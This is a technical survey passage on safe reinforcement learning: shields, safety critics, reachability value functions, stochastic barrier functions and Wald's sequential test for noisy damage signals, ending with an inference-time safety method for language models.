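As with the robot that must reach its charging station, no list of forbidden actions describes all these policies. A list that permits "wait" also permits waiting forever, and one that forbids waiting makes the agent go at once and earn nothing.

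An engineer could add a counter to the state and forbid "wait" once the counter reaches some number $n$. For any $n$, this guarantees that the goal is reached but excludes every policy that sometimes waits longer. Without some limit of this kind, the example has no most permissive strategy. Wen and colleagues used such a counter in their grid experiment.

The "strategy templates" in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) are a different kind of rule that can describe these policies. A template contains up to three types of condition: the agent must never take certain actions, it must eventually stop taking certain others, and if it keeps returning to certain states, it must keep taking one of a given group of actions there. The example needs only one condition, of the third type. If the agent is in the waiting state infinitely often, it must choose "go" infinitely often. Since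 "go" ends the run, the agent can satisfy this only by reaching the goal.

Anand and colleagues compute templates from which transitions are possible, without using the rewards or the transition probabilities, so the requirement stays separate from the task. But the requirement applies to the whole run, so a filter can't determine from a single action whether the agent will meet it.

Their filter therefore intervenes gradually. Each time the agent passes up "go", the filter raises the probability of "go", eventually forcing the agent to take it. Smaller increases let the agent wait longer. Anand and colleagues prove that, with discounted rewards, the filter can be set to reduce the original policy's value by less than any chosen $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the agent can meet the requirement from every state and that the original policy gives every action a positive probability.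 The engineer still has to decide how much reward to give up to reach the goal sooner.

### Learning the rewards while pursuing a goal

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) studies learning under parity objectives, a broad class that includes "visit the charging dock again and again". The agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities, but it must learn the exact probabilities and the rewards while trying to maximise its long-run average reward.

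Křetínský and colleagues observe that, for safety constraints, computing the permitted actions and learning the rewards can be "entirely decoupled". However, a simple two-stage procedure doesn't work for parity objectives. They also note that replacing the objective with a stricter safety requirement, such as a limit on the time between visits to the dock, can leave the agent arbitrarily far from the best reward.

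Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step of work and nothing for each step at the dock. If it visits the dock on every hundredth step, its average reward is 0.99. If it works for longer and longer between visits, its average approaches 1, and it still visits the dock infinitely often. Unlike the agent in the discounted example, this robot attains the best possible value, but it needs unlimited memory to track the growing intervals.

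The results of Křetínský and colleagues begin with an MDP in which the agent can travel from any state to any other with probability one. What a learner can guarantee depends on the objective and on its memory:

- If roaming through all the states forever meets the objective, a learner with unlimited memory can both meet it and attain the best average reward with probability one. It alternates between exploring and following the best policy it has found, for longer and longer periods.
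- A learner with finite memory can meet the objective with probability one. Its average reward is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best with any chosen probability below one. It explores once at length, then follows its best policy and interrupts it at regular intervals to move around at random.
- If the objective must hold surely, the learner watches for signs that it is falling behind. If it has gone too long without visiting the states it needs, it gives up on reward and follows a policy that guarantees the objective.

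Some objectives also force the agent to stop exploring. Křetínský and colleagues give an example with two good regions separated by a state that the agent may visit only finitely often. The agent must eventually settle in one region based on finite data, so it may choose the worse one however carefully it explores. Even with unlimited memory, the most it can guarantee is an average within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with high probability but not with certainty.

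In a general MDP, the agent may enter a part of the state space that it can't leave. The guarantee is then relative only to the best reward available in that part. Křetínský and colleagues leave open how the agent should choose between parts it has not yet explored. Their bound on the amount of exploration also grows exponentially with the number of states.

Learning a safe policy can still be partly separated from learning an optimal one. Before learning begins, an engineer can use the support to find the states from which the agent can meet the objective with probability one, and remove the rest. This calculation takes polynomial time and doesn't use the rewards. But the agent must still pursue the objective while it learns and collects rewards.

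### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Suppose the robot's sensors can't distinguish B from another place, B′, where "fast" is harmless and "slow" causes damage. Each place has a safe action, but neither action is safe in both, so the robot can't guarantee safety from its current sensor readings alone. But if it remembers that it just went left from A, it knows it is at B and can safely go slow.

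In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses the belief support, which is the set of states the agent might be in. After each action, the agent updates this set to the states that the action could have led to and that fit its new observation. It can do this without knowing any probabilities.

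The agent needs only this set to satisfy an almost-sure constraint. "Slow" would risk damage whether B′ has a probability of one half or one in a million. The earlier rule for safe actions therefore applies to sets instead of states. An action is safe if it can't cause damage from any state in the set and if every set that may result has a safe action.

This calculation still doesn't use the rewards, but it can take much longer. A POMDP with $n$ states has $2^n-1$ nonempty sets of states, which is 1,023 for 10 states and more than a million for 20. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) reports that exponential time is enough to decide whether some policy is almost surely safe or almost surely reaches a target. Carr and colleagues describe the combined problem of avoiding bad states and reaching a target as EXPTIME-complete, which means that any algorithm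 for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Polynomial time is enough when the states are fully visible.

Not all the sets need separate treatment. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) proves that if the agent can succeed from one set, it can also succeed from any subset of it, since ruling out possible states never makes the task harder.

Finding the best policy is harder still. Carr and colleagues note that no algorithm can do this for every POMDP, even when the whole model is known. With a discount below 1, an algorithm can get as close to the best policy as desired by planning far enough ahead, because later rewards hardly count. But an algorithm can always solve the safety problem exactly, so treating it separately is useful even when the calculation is long.

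Asking for slightly less than probability one can make a goal much harder to analyse. According to *Revelations*, an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether some policy reaches a target in a POMDP with probability one, but no algorithm can decide in general whether policies can bring that probability arbitrarily close to one. For safety, the two questions have the same answer. *Revealing POMDPs* (2025) adds that calculating the best achievable probability of meeting a parity objective is also undecidable in general, even for policies with finite memory.

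Remembering only the belief support, which is the set of possible states, may not be enough to meet a requirement on the long-run average reward. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) gives cases where a policy with finite memory can meet such a requirement almost surely, but only if it remembers more than this set. Deciding whether a suitable policy with finite memory exists is EXPTIME-complete, and the question is undecidable if the policy may use infinite memory.

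The worst case does not always occur in practice. Carr and colleagues built shields for six grid-based tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps from an uncertain starting position. One task, in which a rover must manage its fuel, has 270 states and therefore about $10^{81}$ possible sets of states. They computed its shield in six seconds with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a solution without listing every case.

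They then trained a standard learning algorithm for 5,000 episodes on each task. An episode could contain at most one violation. The average numbers of violations were:

| Learning setting | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents had learned to avoid many unsafe actions by the time the shield was gone, especially if it was removed gradually, but only a permanent shield prevented every violation. Telling an agent which states it might be in, without a shield, helped it learn but didn't make it safe, because that information doesn't include what its next action could lead to.

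The shield also often sped up learning. In the maze, an agent acting at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. When it had to escape from a faster robot, an agent acting at random reached the exit in about 1 per cent of runs without a shield and 8 per cent with one. The shield made little difference to learning in that task because it rarely restricted the agent's choices.

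A shield that only blocks actions can't make an agent reach a target, because the agent may keep taking permitted actions forever without getting there. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent will reach the target almost surely if it is "fair", meaning that it keeps trying every permitted action in the situations it keeps returning to. An agent is fair if it chooses every permitted action with some fixed positive probability. This is the random solution to the "wait" and "go" problem, and it doesn't limit how long the agent may take.

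All these guarantees require the engineer to know the possible transitions in advance. If the agent only has to avoid damage, the model may include transitions that don't exist, since they can only make the shield stricter. But the list of transitions has to be exact if the agent must reach a target, because the shield might otherwise keep it on a route that exists only in the model.

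## Continuous states and neural networks

Calculating $B^*$ requires a label for every state-action pair, but a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values. An engineer can divide the values into a grid, as Castellano and colleagues did for their simulated room, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, a grid has 10,000 cells for two variables and a trillion for six. Oh and colleagues put the limit of such methods at six continuous variables, but their benchmark has more than 40.

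The calculation may also never finish. Suppose a robot balances on a ridge and falls if it gets a metre from the crest. At each step its distance from the crest doubles, and it can then push itself back by up to 10 centimetres. From 10 centimetres or less it can stay up forever, because doubling takes it to 20 at most and the push brings it back to 10. From any greater distance it eventually falls. The iteration starts by treating every state as safe, then marks distances of 55 centimetres or more as unsafe in round one, 32.5 or more in round two and 21.25 or more in round three. The threshold approaches 10 centimetres but never reaches it, so after any finite number of rounds, some states from which the robot will eventually fall still count as safe.

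### Safety critics and the discounted equation

A safety critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts whether the agent can still avoid failure after taking a given action in a given state. It replaces the table and also makes predictions for states that never occurred in training.

Many critics learn from a safety margin $g(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, instead of a yes-or-no damage signal. The margin is negative in failure states and at least zero elsewhere. A run fails if its smallest margin is negative, so the value of a state is the largest worst-case margin that any policy can achieve:

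$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{t\ge 0}g(s_t).$$

A state is safe exactly if $V(s)\ge 0$. If each action leads to a single next state $s'$, the value satisfies

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_{a}V(s')\Big\}.$$

Like the finite-state barrier equation, this one has no discount and can have several solutions. For a robot that never moves, it reduces to $V(s)=\min\{g(s),V(s)\}$, which is true for any value of $V(s)$ up to $g(s)$.

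Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, used a discount to remove the extra solutions:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{g(s),\ \max_{a}V(s')\Big\}.$$

One can think of $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues for another step. As in the ordinary Bellman equation, the discount shrinks the gap between any two guesses, so the equation has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it. For the parked robot, the solution is $g(s)$. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned results against exact and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

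However, the solution is no longer the true worst-case margin. It mixes the present margin with the future one, so a comfortable present can outweigh a distant failure. Suppose a cart without brakes rolls towards a drop at one metre per step. Its margin is its distance from the edge, or $-1$ once it has gone over. Every position is unsafe, but the discounted value at $n$ metres is

$$V(n)=(1-\gamma)\,n+\gamma V(n-1),\qquad V(0)=-1,$$

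where 0 stands for a cart that has gone over. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value is $-0.8$ at one metre, $-0.52$ at two, $-0.17$ at three and $+0.25$ at four. The critic therefore labels the cart safe from four metres onwards. A discount closer to 1 moves this false boundary further away, but the updates then take longer to converge:

| Discount | Distance from which the doomed cart counts as safe | Rounds of updates to shrink an error to 1% |
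|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 metres | 44 |
| 0.99 | 14 metres | 459 |
| 0.9999 | 141 metres | about 46,000 |

The discounted value is never below the true one, because averaging the minimum with the current margin cannot lower it. An exact solution may therefore accept a doomed state, but it never rejects a safe one. The extra solutions of the barrier equation reject safe states but never accept doomed ones.

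A stricter threshold helps only partly. If the engineer accepts only values of at least 1, the cart with $\gamma=0.9$ counts as safe from six metres instead of four. This threshold also excludes every safe state with a margin below 1.

Engineers can also raise the discount towards 1 during training, since the solution approaches the true value as the discount nears 1. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *λ-Reachability* that the discount then controls both the stability of learning and the accuracy of the result. Their method looks a random number of steps ahead and records the worst margin. It sometimes also includes the critic's estimate of what happens after those steps, but less often the further ahead it has looked. One parameter sets how far ahead it looks, and another keeps the updates stable. In tests with simulated and real humanoid robots, its critics located the boundary of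 the safe set more accurately than critics trained with one-step updates. However, they estimate the safety of a fixed policy, not the best achievable safety.

### Discounting without moving the boundary

Discounting does not have to shift the boundary. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply future margins by the discount instead of averaging them with the present one. They work in continuous time and without randomness. For an agent that has to avoid failure, the corresponding equation in discrete time is

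$$V(s)=\min\Big\{g(s),\ \gamma\max_{a}V(s')\Big\}.$$

This equation also has a single solution. Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so for any discount the solution is negative exactly at the unsafe states. The cart's value at $n$ metres is now $-\gamma^{n}$, which is negative at every distance. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) contains a similar result for systems that must reach a target while avoiding failure.

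The remaining difficulty is that safe and unsafe states can have nearly equal values. A state that is safe forever has a value of 0, because its discounted margins shrink towards zero. With $\gamma=0.9$, the doomed cart at 100 metres has a value of about $-0.00003$. A small error in a neural network's estimate of either value could therefore reverse the label.

In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) change the task so that discounting can make a state look worse than it is but not better. Their agent has to reach a target, such as a standstill, without failing on the way. If the run ends early, it counts as a success only if the agent is already at the target. The cart never comes to a standstill, so it counts as unsafe at every distance. The method may reject states from which the agent needs a long time to reach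 the target, but it rejects fewer of them as the discount approaches 1.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires the agent to reach a base set. An agent that stays safe until it arrives, after $k$ steps, earns $\beta^{k}$, where $\beta$ is a discount factor. The average is positive exactly when the agent can arrive safely. A more distant base set lowers this average but does not change which states can succeed.

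### Solutions of the binary equation

Castellano and colleagues avoid discounting altogether in their 2024 work. Their states are continuous, but there are finitely many actions, and each leads to a single next state $s'=F(s,a)$. Let $i(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a failure state and 0 otherwise. The critic $b(s,a)$ is 1 for unsafe pairs and 0 for safe ones, and satisfies

$$b(s,a)=i(s)+\big(1-i(s)\big)\min_{a'}b(s',a').$$

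As in a finite MDP, one solution labels every pair unsafe, and Castellano and colleagues call it spurious. Their theorem describes all the others. For any such solution, let $\mathcal C$ be the set of states with at least one action labelled 0. Then:

- The agent can stay in $\mathcal C$ forever without failing.
- Any policy that avoids the actions labelled 1 keeps the agent in $\mathcal C$.
- The agent can't enter $\mathcal C$ from outside.

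The last property holds because an action that led into $\mathcal C$ from outside would have label 0, so the state it was taken from would already belong to $\mathcal C$. Failure states are an exception, but runs end there.

$\mathcal C$ need not contain every safe state, even though Castellano and colleagues call these sets maximal. Suppose a robot can park safely in either of two rooms with no door between them. One solution labels both rooms safe, but another labels one room safe and all of the other unsafe.

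The engineer can rule out some of these solutions by using points already known to be safe, such as points near a resting position or from recordings of a safe policy. One such point excludes the solution in which everything is unsafe. By the last property in the list, every state from which the agent can reach that point without failing must also be labeled safe. To recover the whole safe set, the engineer needs enough points that the agent can reach at least one from every safe state. In the example with two rooms, that means at least one point in each room.

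The theorem assumes that transitions are deterministic. Suppose a state's only action leads into $\mathcal C$ with probability 0.99 and to failure otherwise. The state is unsafe and lies outside $\mathcal C$, but the agent can enter $\mathcal C$ from it. The first two properties still hold with random transitions if the equation uses the worst possible next state, as the finite-state version does.

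### Learning to keep a pendulum up

To learn a solution, Castellano and colleagues train a neural network that outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each action, and treat 0.5 or more as unsafe. The procedure is:

1. Train the network on the pairs known to be safe.
2. Run episodes in which the agent chooses at random among the actions that the network labels safe.
3. Label the recorded transitions with the right-hand side of the binary equation, and add the unsafe ones to the training data.
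4. Train the network until it reproduces every label. Recompute the labels with the updated network, and repeat until they agree.
5. Return to step 2.

They tested this on a simulated pendulum that must not fall past the horizontal. The state is the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, and the agent chooses among five torques. The known safe pairs came from a small grid around the upright position. Episodes began in states from which the agent could avoid failure, and lasted at most 200 steps. The researchers compared the network with a critic trained on the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues, with a discount of 0.9999 and several thresholds.

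Over five random seeds, the binary critic led to fewer failures during training. After training, a policy that chose at random among the actions the critic labelled safe had a perfect or almost perfect safety rate (the paper gives both descriptions). The discounted critic was fully safe only with strict thresholds, which left the agent less variety in its actions. Castellano and colleagues measured this variety by entropy, which is highest when a policy chooses evenly among many actions. Variety matters because an agent that later learns a task inside the safe set needs a range of actions to choose from.

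The experiment does not isolate the effect of the equation, because the binary critic had the known safe points, the discounted one learned from a numerical margin, and the two agents explored by different rules. The pendulum has only two state variables, so an engineer could compute the safe set on a grid, as the researchers did to check their result.

The theorem does not cover the trained network either. It requires the equation to hold at every state, but training checks it only on a finite number of recorded transitions. At other states, the network may label a doomed state safe. Oh and colleagues' value-based filter had violations for a similar reason. Hsu and colleagues treat the network as an "untrusted oracle" and require a separate supervisor to check its proposals.

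### Noise

With noise, safety depends first on whether the noise has a limit. Suppose gusts push the robot on the ridge up to 2 centimetres in either direction after each of its own moves. The robot can stay up forever if it starts at 8 centimetres or less. From 8, doubling takes it to 16, its push brings it back to 6, and the worst gust returns it to 8. An engineer can compute this region by treating the wind as an opponent, as in a safety game. Rao and colleagues do so in their joint method, where an adversary sees the agent's action and then picks the most harmful disturbance from a finite set.

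Gaussian noise is unbounded. If the typical gust is 2 centimetres, a gust of more than a metre is extremely unlikely but still has positive probability. Every step on the ridge therefore carries some risk, wherever the robot stands and whatever it does, so no policy is almost surely safe.

Small risks also add up. If each step carries a risk of 0.001, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 per cent. For 10,000 steps it is about 0.005 per cent. If the risk per step never falls below some positive number, the chance of surviving forever is zero.

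Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that long-run survival requires a region of almost-sure safety. Their system moves according to

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,d_t),$$

where $d_t$ is a random disturbance and $f$ includes any policy that controls the system. The result has three conditions:

- The set $X$ of acceptable states is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
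- The function $f$ is known and continuous.
- The disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution, whose support is a known compact set.

For continuous noise, the support contains every point around which even the smallest neighbourhood has positive probability. The probabilities themselves may be unknown.

Wu and colleagues show in a lemma that there is a state from which the system has a positive probability of staying in $X$ forever if and only if $X$ contains a nonempty set where the system, once inside, stays forever with probability one. They then show that if such a set exists, there is also a compact one that no disturbance in the support can push the system out of.

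If such a set exists, a system that starts in it survives with probability one. For the other direction, suppose no such set exists. Then the system can leave $X$ from every state, because any states from which it could not leave would form such a set. Since $f$ is continuous and $X$ is compact, there are $n$ and $p>0$ such that, from every state in $X$, the system leaves within $n$ steps with probability at least $p$. The probability of surviving $kn$ steps is therefore at most $(1-p)^k$, which tends to zero as $k$ grows.

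On the ridge with limited gusts, a robot that always pushes back towards the crest as hard as it needs to is certain to survive if it starts within 8 centimetres of the crest, and certain to fall if it starts 12 or more centimetres away. If all gusts between −2 and 2 centimetres are equally likely, it has an even chance of surviving from 10 centimetres. It survives from there only if the gusts help push it back to within 8 centimetres, where it can no longer fall. If there were no position where the robot could withstand the worst gust, it would have no chance of surviving forever from any starting point.

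Wu and colleagues use the result to certify systems whose noise distribution is unknown. They first compute a region that the system can't leave, using only the dynamics and the support of the noise. They then use sampled disturbances to show that the system reaches this region safely, within a fixed time, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. This bound holds with confidence $1-\delta$ because it relies on samples.

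The continuity condition excludes some learned policies. A policy that switches abruptly between five torques, as in the pendulum experiment, generally makes $f$ discontinuous. The lemma also concerns only survival forever, and a robot whose chance of surviving forever is zero may still last for years.

### A false guarantee in continuous time

Control theorists use "barrier function" for a smooth function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary. Without noise, a controller keeps the system inside by ensuring that

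$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -h.$$

Then $h$ shrinks at most exponentially and never reaches zero. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended this rule to systems with continuous random noise by requiring the average rate of change of $h$ to be at least $-h$. According to its Theorem 3, the system then stays safe with probability one.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes the theorem with a simple example. A particle moves along a line by Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, and is safe while its position $x$ is at least zero. Take $h(x)=x$. The particle has no tendency to move either way, so the average rate of change of $h$ is 0. This is at least $-x$ wherever $x$ is positive, so the condition holds, but the particle still crosses zero. If it starts at 1 and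 the noise has unit strength, the probability that it has crossed is 32 per cent by time 1 and 92 per cent by time 100.

The original proof divides time at the moments when $h$ rises above or falls below a small threshold, and argues from one interval to the next. But a Brownian path that reaches the threshold immediately crosses it infinitely many times. As a result, So and colleagues show, all these moments coincide, and the intervals never cover the time that follows.

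They also prove that a different kind of barrier function does guarantee safety with probability one. It grows to infinity at the boundary, like $1/h$, and the controller must limit its average rate of growth. Let $\mu$ be the average rate of change of $h$ and $\sigma$ the strength of its noise. For $1/h$, the condition becomes

$$\mu\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma^{2}}{h}-h^{2}\alpha(h),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. Near the boundary the first term dominates. With $\sigma=1$, the controller has to push inwards at a rate of about 100 when $h=0.01$, and about 1,000 when $h=0.001$.

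An unlimited push is necessary to keep the system from the boundary with probability one, but it is not sufficient. In the case So and colleagues consider, the push satisfies $\mu/\sigma^2=c\,h^{-q}$ for constants $c$ and $q$. If $q$ is below 1 and the noise does not die out, the system reaches the boundary with positive probability, even when $q$ and $c$ are positive and the push grows without limit. If $q$ is above 1 and $c$ is positive, or $q=1$ and $c$ is at least ½, then with probability one the system never reaches the boundary.

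*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also notes that such controllers need unbounded inputs at the boundary, which no real motor can supply. With a limited motor and Brownian noise that persists at the boundary, almost-sure safety is unattainable. Nishimura and Hoshino's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (2022) therefore adds a version that estimates the probability of staying safe.

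### Accepting some risk

Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the engineer set a limit on the probability of failure within $T$ steps, partly to cover systems for which no policy is almost surely safe. They use a third kind of barrier function, a non-negative function that is small at the start and large in unsafe states. If it starts at no more than $\eta$, is at least $\nu$ in every unsafe state, and rises by at most $c$ per step on average, then

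$$\mathbb P(\text{failure within } T \text{ steps})\le\frac{\eta+cT}{\nu}.$$

With $\eta=0.01$, $c=0.00001$ and $\nu=1$, the limit is 2 per cent for 1,000 steps. For 100,000 steps it exceeds 100 per cent, so it provides no guarantee.

The algorithm from Majumdar and colleagues learns this function and the policy together from data, and adjusts actions that the function marks as unsafe. On seven simulated tasks, they report guaranteed safety probabilities from 0.572 for a car on a hill to 0.972 for an inverted pendulum. There were between 24 and 105,113 safety violations per task during training. The final policies had no safety costs in tests on five of the seven tasks, and earned more reward than the four comparison methods on the four largest tasks.

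The guaranteed probabilities depend on a questionable formula for $c$. The average rise must be at most $c$ in every state, but the published formula sets $c$ to the smallest value over all states instead of the largest. If the software follows this formula, the stated probabilities may be too high.

With a positive risk limit, the best way to use the permitted risk again depends on the rewards. An engineer can avoid this by assuming a limit on the noise and requiring almost-sure safety under that assumption. Suppose the robot on the ridge is safe against all gusts that push it by up to 2 centimetres, and the chance of a stronger gust is one in a million per step. Its chance of falling within 1,000 steps is then at most 0.001. The safe region still does not depend on the rewards, but the guarantee depends on the estimate of how often gusts exceed the limit.

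## Damage signals that are noisy or learned

All the guarantees so far assume that the damage signal equals 1 exactly when damage occurs. Real sensors have errors, and some kinds of harm have no sensor, so a trained model has to estimate whether they occurred. A missed event leaves an unsafe action on the permitted list, and a false alarm permanently removes a safe one.

### Missed events and false alarms

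If a sensor misses a random share $m$ of damaging events, a pair that causes damage with probability $p$ sets off the signal with probability $p(1-m)$, so the barrier learner needs $1/(p(1-m))$ samples on average to flag it. If the sensor misses half the damage from "fast", detection takes 200 tries on average instead of 100, and the learner causes damage twice on average by the time it flags the pair. If the sensor misses 90 per cent, that average rises to ten. An engineer who uses the minimum transition probability $\rho$ to decide when to stop must replace it with $\rho(1-m)$. For $\rho=0.001$ and $m=0.5$, the number of clean trials needed for 95 per cent confidence doubles to 5,990.

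Systematic misses are worse because no amount of data reveals them. If a robot's bumper never registers scrapes along its side, an action that causes only such scrapes never sets off the signal, so the learner solves a problem in which side scrapes do not count as damage.

False alarms do lasting harm because the barrier learner can lower an entry to $-\infty$ but never raise it again. With a false-alarm rate of 0.001 per visit, the chance that the learner has banned a safe pair after 1,000 visits is

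$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

After 5,000 visits, the chance that a safe pair has been banned is 99.3 per cent. Estimating the support instead limits the number of visits, but with the 286 samples per pair from the earlier example, a quarter of the safe pairs would still be banned.

The bans also spread backwards. In the two-route example, C has only one action. If the learner bans it after a false alarm, C has no permitted action, so the learner bans "right" the next time it goes that way. The best remaining value at A then falls from 4.5 to 1.8. If the learner has already flagged "fast" and bans "slow" after another false alarm, it bans "left" too, and the agent has no permitted action at A.

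Long routes through states with few actions are the most vulnerable to false alarms. In a corridor of 20 states with one action each, 100 trips make 2,000 visits, with an 86 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A single false alarm eventually closes the corridor, because the ban moves back by one state per trip until it reaches the entrance.

### Wald's sequential test

The obvious remedy is to ask for more than one damaging event before dropping an action. For slot machines, Castellano and colleagues do this with a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. The player first chooses three numbers:

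- The tolerance $\mu$ is the highest acceptable damage rate.
- The slack $\varepsilon$ sets a margin below it. The test protects machines whose damage rate is at most $\mu-\varepsilon$.
- The error rate $\alpha$ limits the chance of discarding a protected machine.

After $n$ pulls with $k$ damaging events, the player computes how much better a damage rate of $\mu$ explains the record than a rate of $\mu-\varepsilon$:

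$$\Lambda=k\log\frac{\mu}{\mu-\varepsilon}+(n-k)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-\mu+\varepsilon}.$$

The player discards the machine as soon as $\Lambda$ reaches $\log(1/\alpha)$, and otherwise keeps pulling. The test never declares a machine safe.

With $\mu=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.05$, each damaging pull adds 0.693 to $\Lambda$, each harmless pull subtracts 0.054, and the threshold is 2.996. The player therefore needs at least five damaging pulls to discard a machine, and about 13 harmless pulls cancel one damaging pull.

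The error limit follows from the threshold. Any record that reaches the threshold is at least 20 times as likely under a damage rate of 0.1 as under 0.05. The probabilities of all such records add up to at most 1 under the higher rate, so they add up to at most 0.05 under the lower one. This limit holds however long the player continues, while the rule of dropping a machine at its first damage has no such limit.

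A machine with a damage rate above $\mu$ reaches the threshold with probability one, because $\Lambda$ rises on average with every pull. Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of pulls by

$$1+\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)},$$

where

$$\mathrm{kl}(x,y)=x\log\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

With $x=\mu$ and $y=\mu-\varepsilon$, this is the average rise in $\Lambda$ per pull when the damage rate is exactly $\mu$. In the example, the rise is 0.02065 and the bound is about 146 pulls.

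The published proof has a small slip. It treats the last pull as if it added only the average amount, but the last pull always causes damage and adds 0.693. A sound bound is

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)+\log\big(\mu/(\mu-\varepsilon)\big)}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu,\mu-\varepsilon)},$$

which gives about 179 pulls. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.01 raises this to 257. Halving the slack is more expensive and raises it to about 800, because nearby damage rates are hard to tell apart. At the other extreme, as $\varepsilon$ approaches $\mu$, a single damaging pull becomes enough, and the test turns into the earlier zero-tolerance rule.

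Castellano and colleagues tried the test on 1,000 simulated machines with damage rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2. The tolerance was 0.1, so about half the machines were unsafe. They averaged 16 runs for each of several settings. The player eventually discarded all the unsafe machines. With larger values of $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, the player pulled unsafe machines fewer times but also discarded more safe ones.

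Castellano and colleagues give more detail for a slack of 0.05 and an error rate of 0.1, where the published bound is about 112 pulls. Most unsafe machines needed fewer pulls than that, and the average was also lower. The mistake in the proof did not affect these results noticeably because most of the unsafe machines had damage rates well above 0.1. At a damage rate of 0.2, $\Lambda$ rises more than four times as fast as at 0.1.

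The test has no guarantee for machines with damage rates between $\mu-\varepsilon$ and $\mu$. With a slack of 0.05, $\Lambda$ rises on average for any damage rate above 0.072, so the player eventually discards machines between that rate and $\mu$ as well. In the experiment, these would be more than a quarter of the machines that met the tolerance.

### Real damage and known noise

If the damage is real, the almost-sure constraint is no longer enforced once the tolerance is positive. The test is designed to keep most machines with a damage rate of 0.05, and a player who pulls one of them 100 times has a 99.4 per cent chance of causing damage at least once.

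The same test can preserve the constraint if the unwanted signals are false alarms and the engineer knows enough about them. Suppose harmless machines set off the signal at a rate of at most 0.001, while every machine that causes real damage sets it off at a rate of at least 0.01. The engineer can then choose $\mu=0.01$ and $\mu-\varepsilon=0.001$. With probability one, the player eventually discards every machine that causes real damage, after an average of at most 377 pulls each. The player keeps each harmless machine with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This works only if real damage is more frequent than false alarms. If "fast" caused damage once in 10,000 tries, the test could not distinguish its damage signals from false alarms.

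For MDPs, Castellano and colleagues instead relax the constraint with a damage budget. The budget counts damaging events, so it also relies on a correct signal, and every false alarm uses up part of it. Alternatively, an engineer could apply Wald's test to the damage signal of each state-action pair, then use the ordinary rule to find the actions that lead to states with no safe action.

Because wrong bans spread, the error rate would have to be small. With 400 pairs and $\alpha=0.05$, the test could wrongly ban up to 20 safe pairs on average. Dividing $\alpha$ by 400 keeps the chance of any wrong ban below 5 per cent. In the example with known noise, this roughly doubles the number of pulls, from 377 to about 800.

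### Language models

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token, then each action has exactly one outcome, which is the old state with that token added to the end. The engineer therefore knows every transition in advance and has no support to estimate, but doesn't know which responses are harmful.

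In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) impose an almost-sure constraint on this MDP. A separate, already trained cost model assigns a safety cost to each partial response, and the total cost must stay within a budget. As in Sauté RL, they add the remaining budget to the state and apply a large penalty once it runs out.

Ji and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and an optimal policy has a finite expected cost, that policy stays within the budget with probability one and is the best policy that does so. The reason is the same as for the barrier function. They also prove that the problem can be solved using the language model's internal state instead of the text, provided that state determines the same costs and transitions.

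Finding the optimal policy exactly is out of the question, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. Their practical method, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and searches among its outputs:

1. Sample several short continuations from the language model.
2. Use a small critic network to predict whether each one will end within the budget, and how useful the finished response will be.
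3. Give the large penalty to those that the critic expects to exceed the budget, and rank the rest by predicted usefulness.
4. Keep the best few and extend them in the same way until the responses are complete. The cost model's actual total then replaces the critic's prediction.

If none of the samples looks safe, the method avoids repeating the tokens that failed, so that the next samples differ more.

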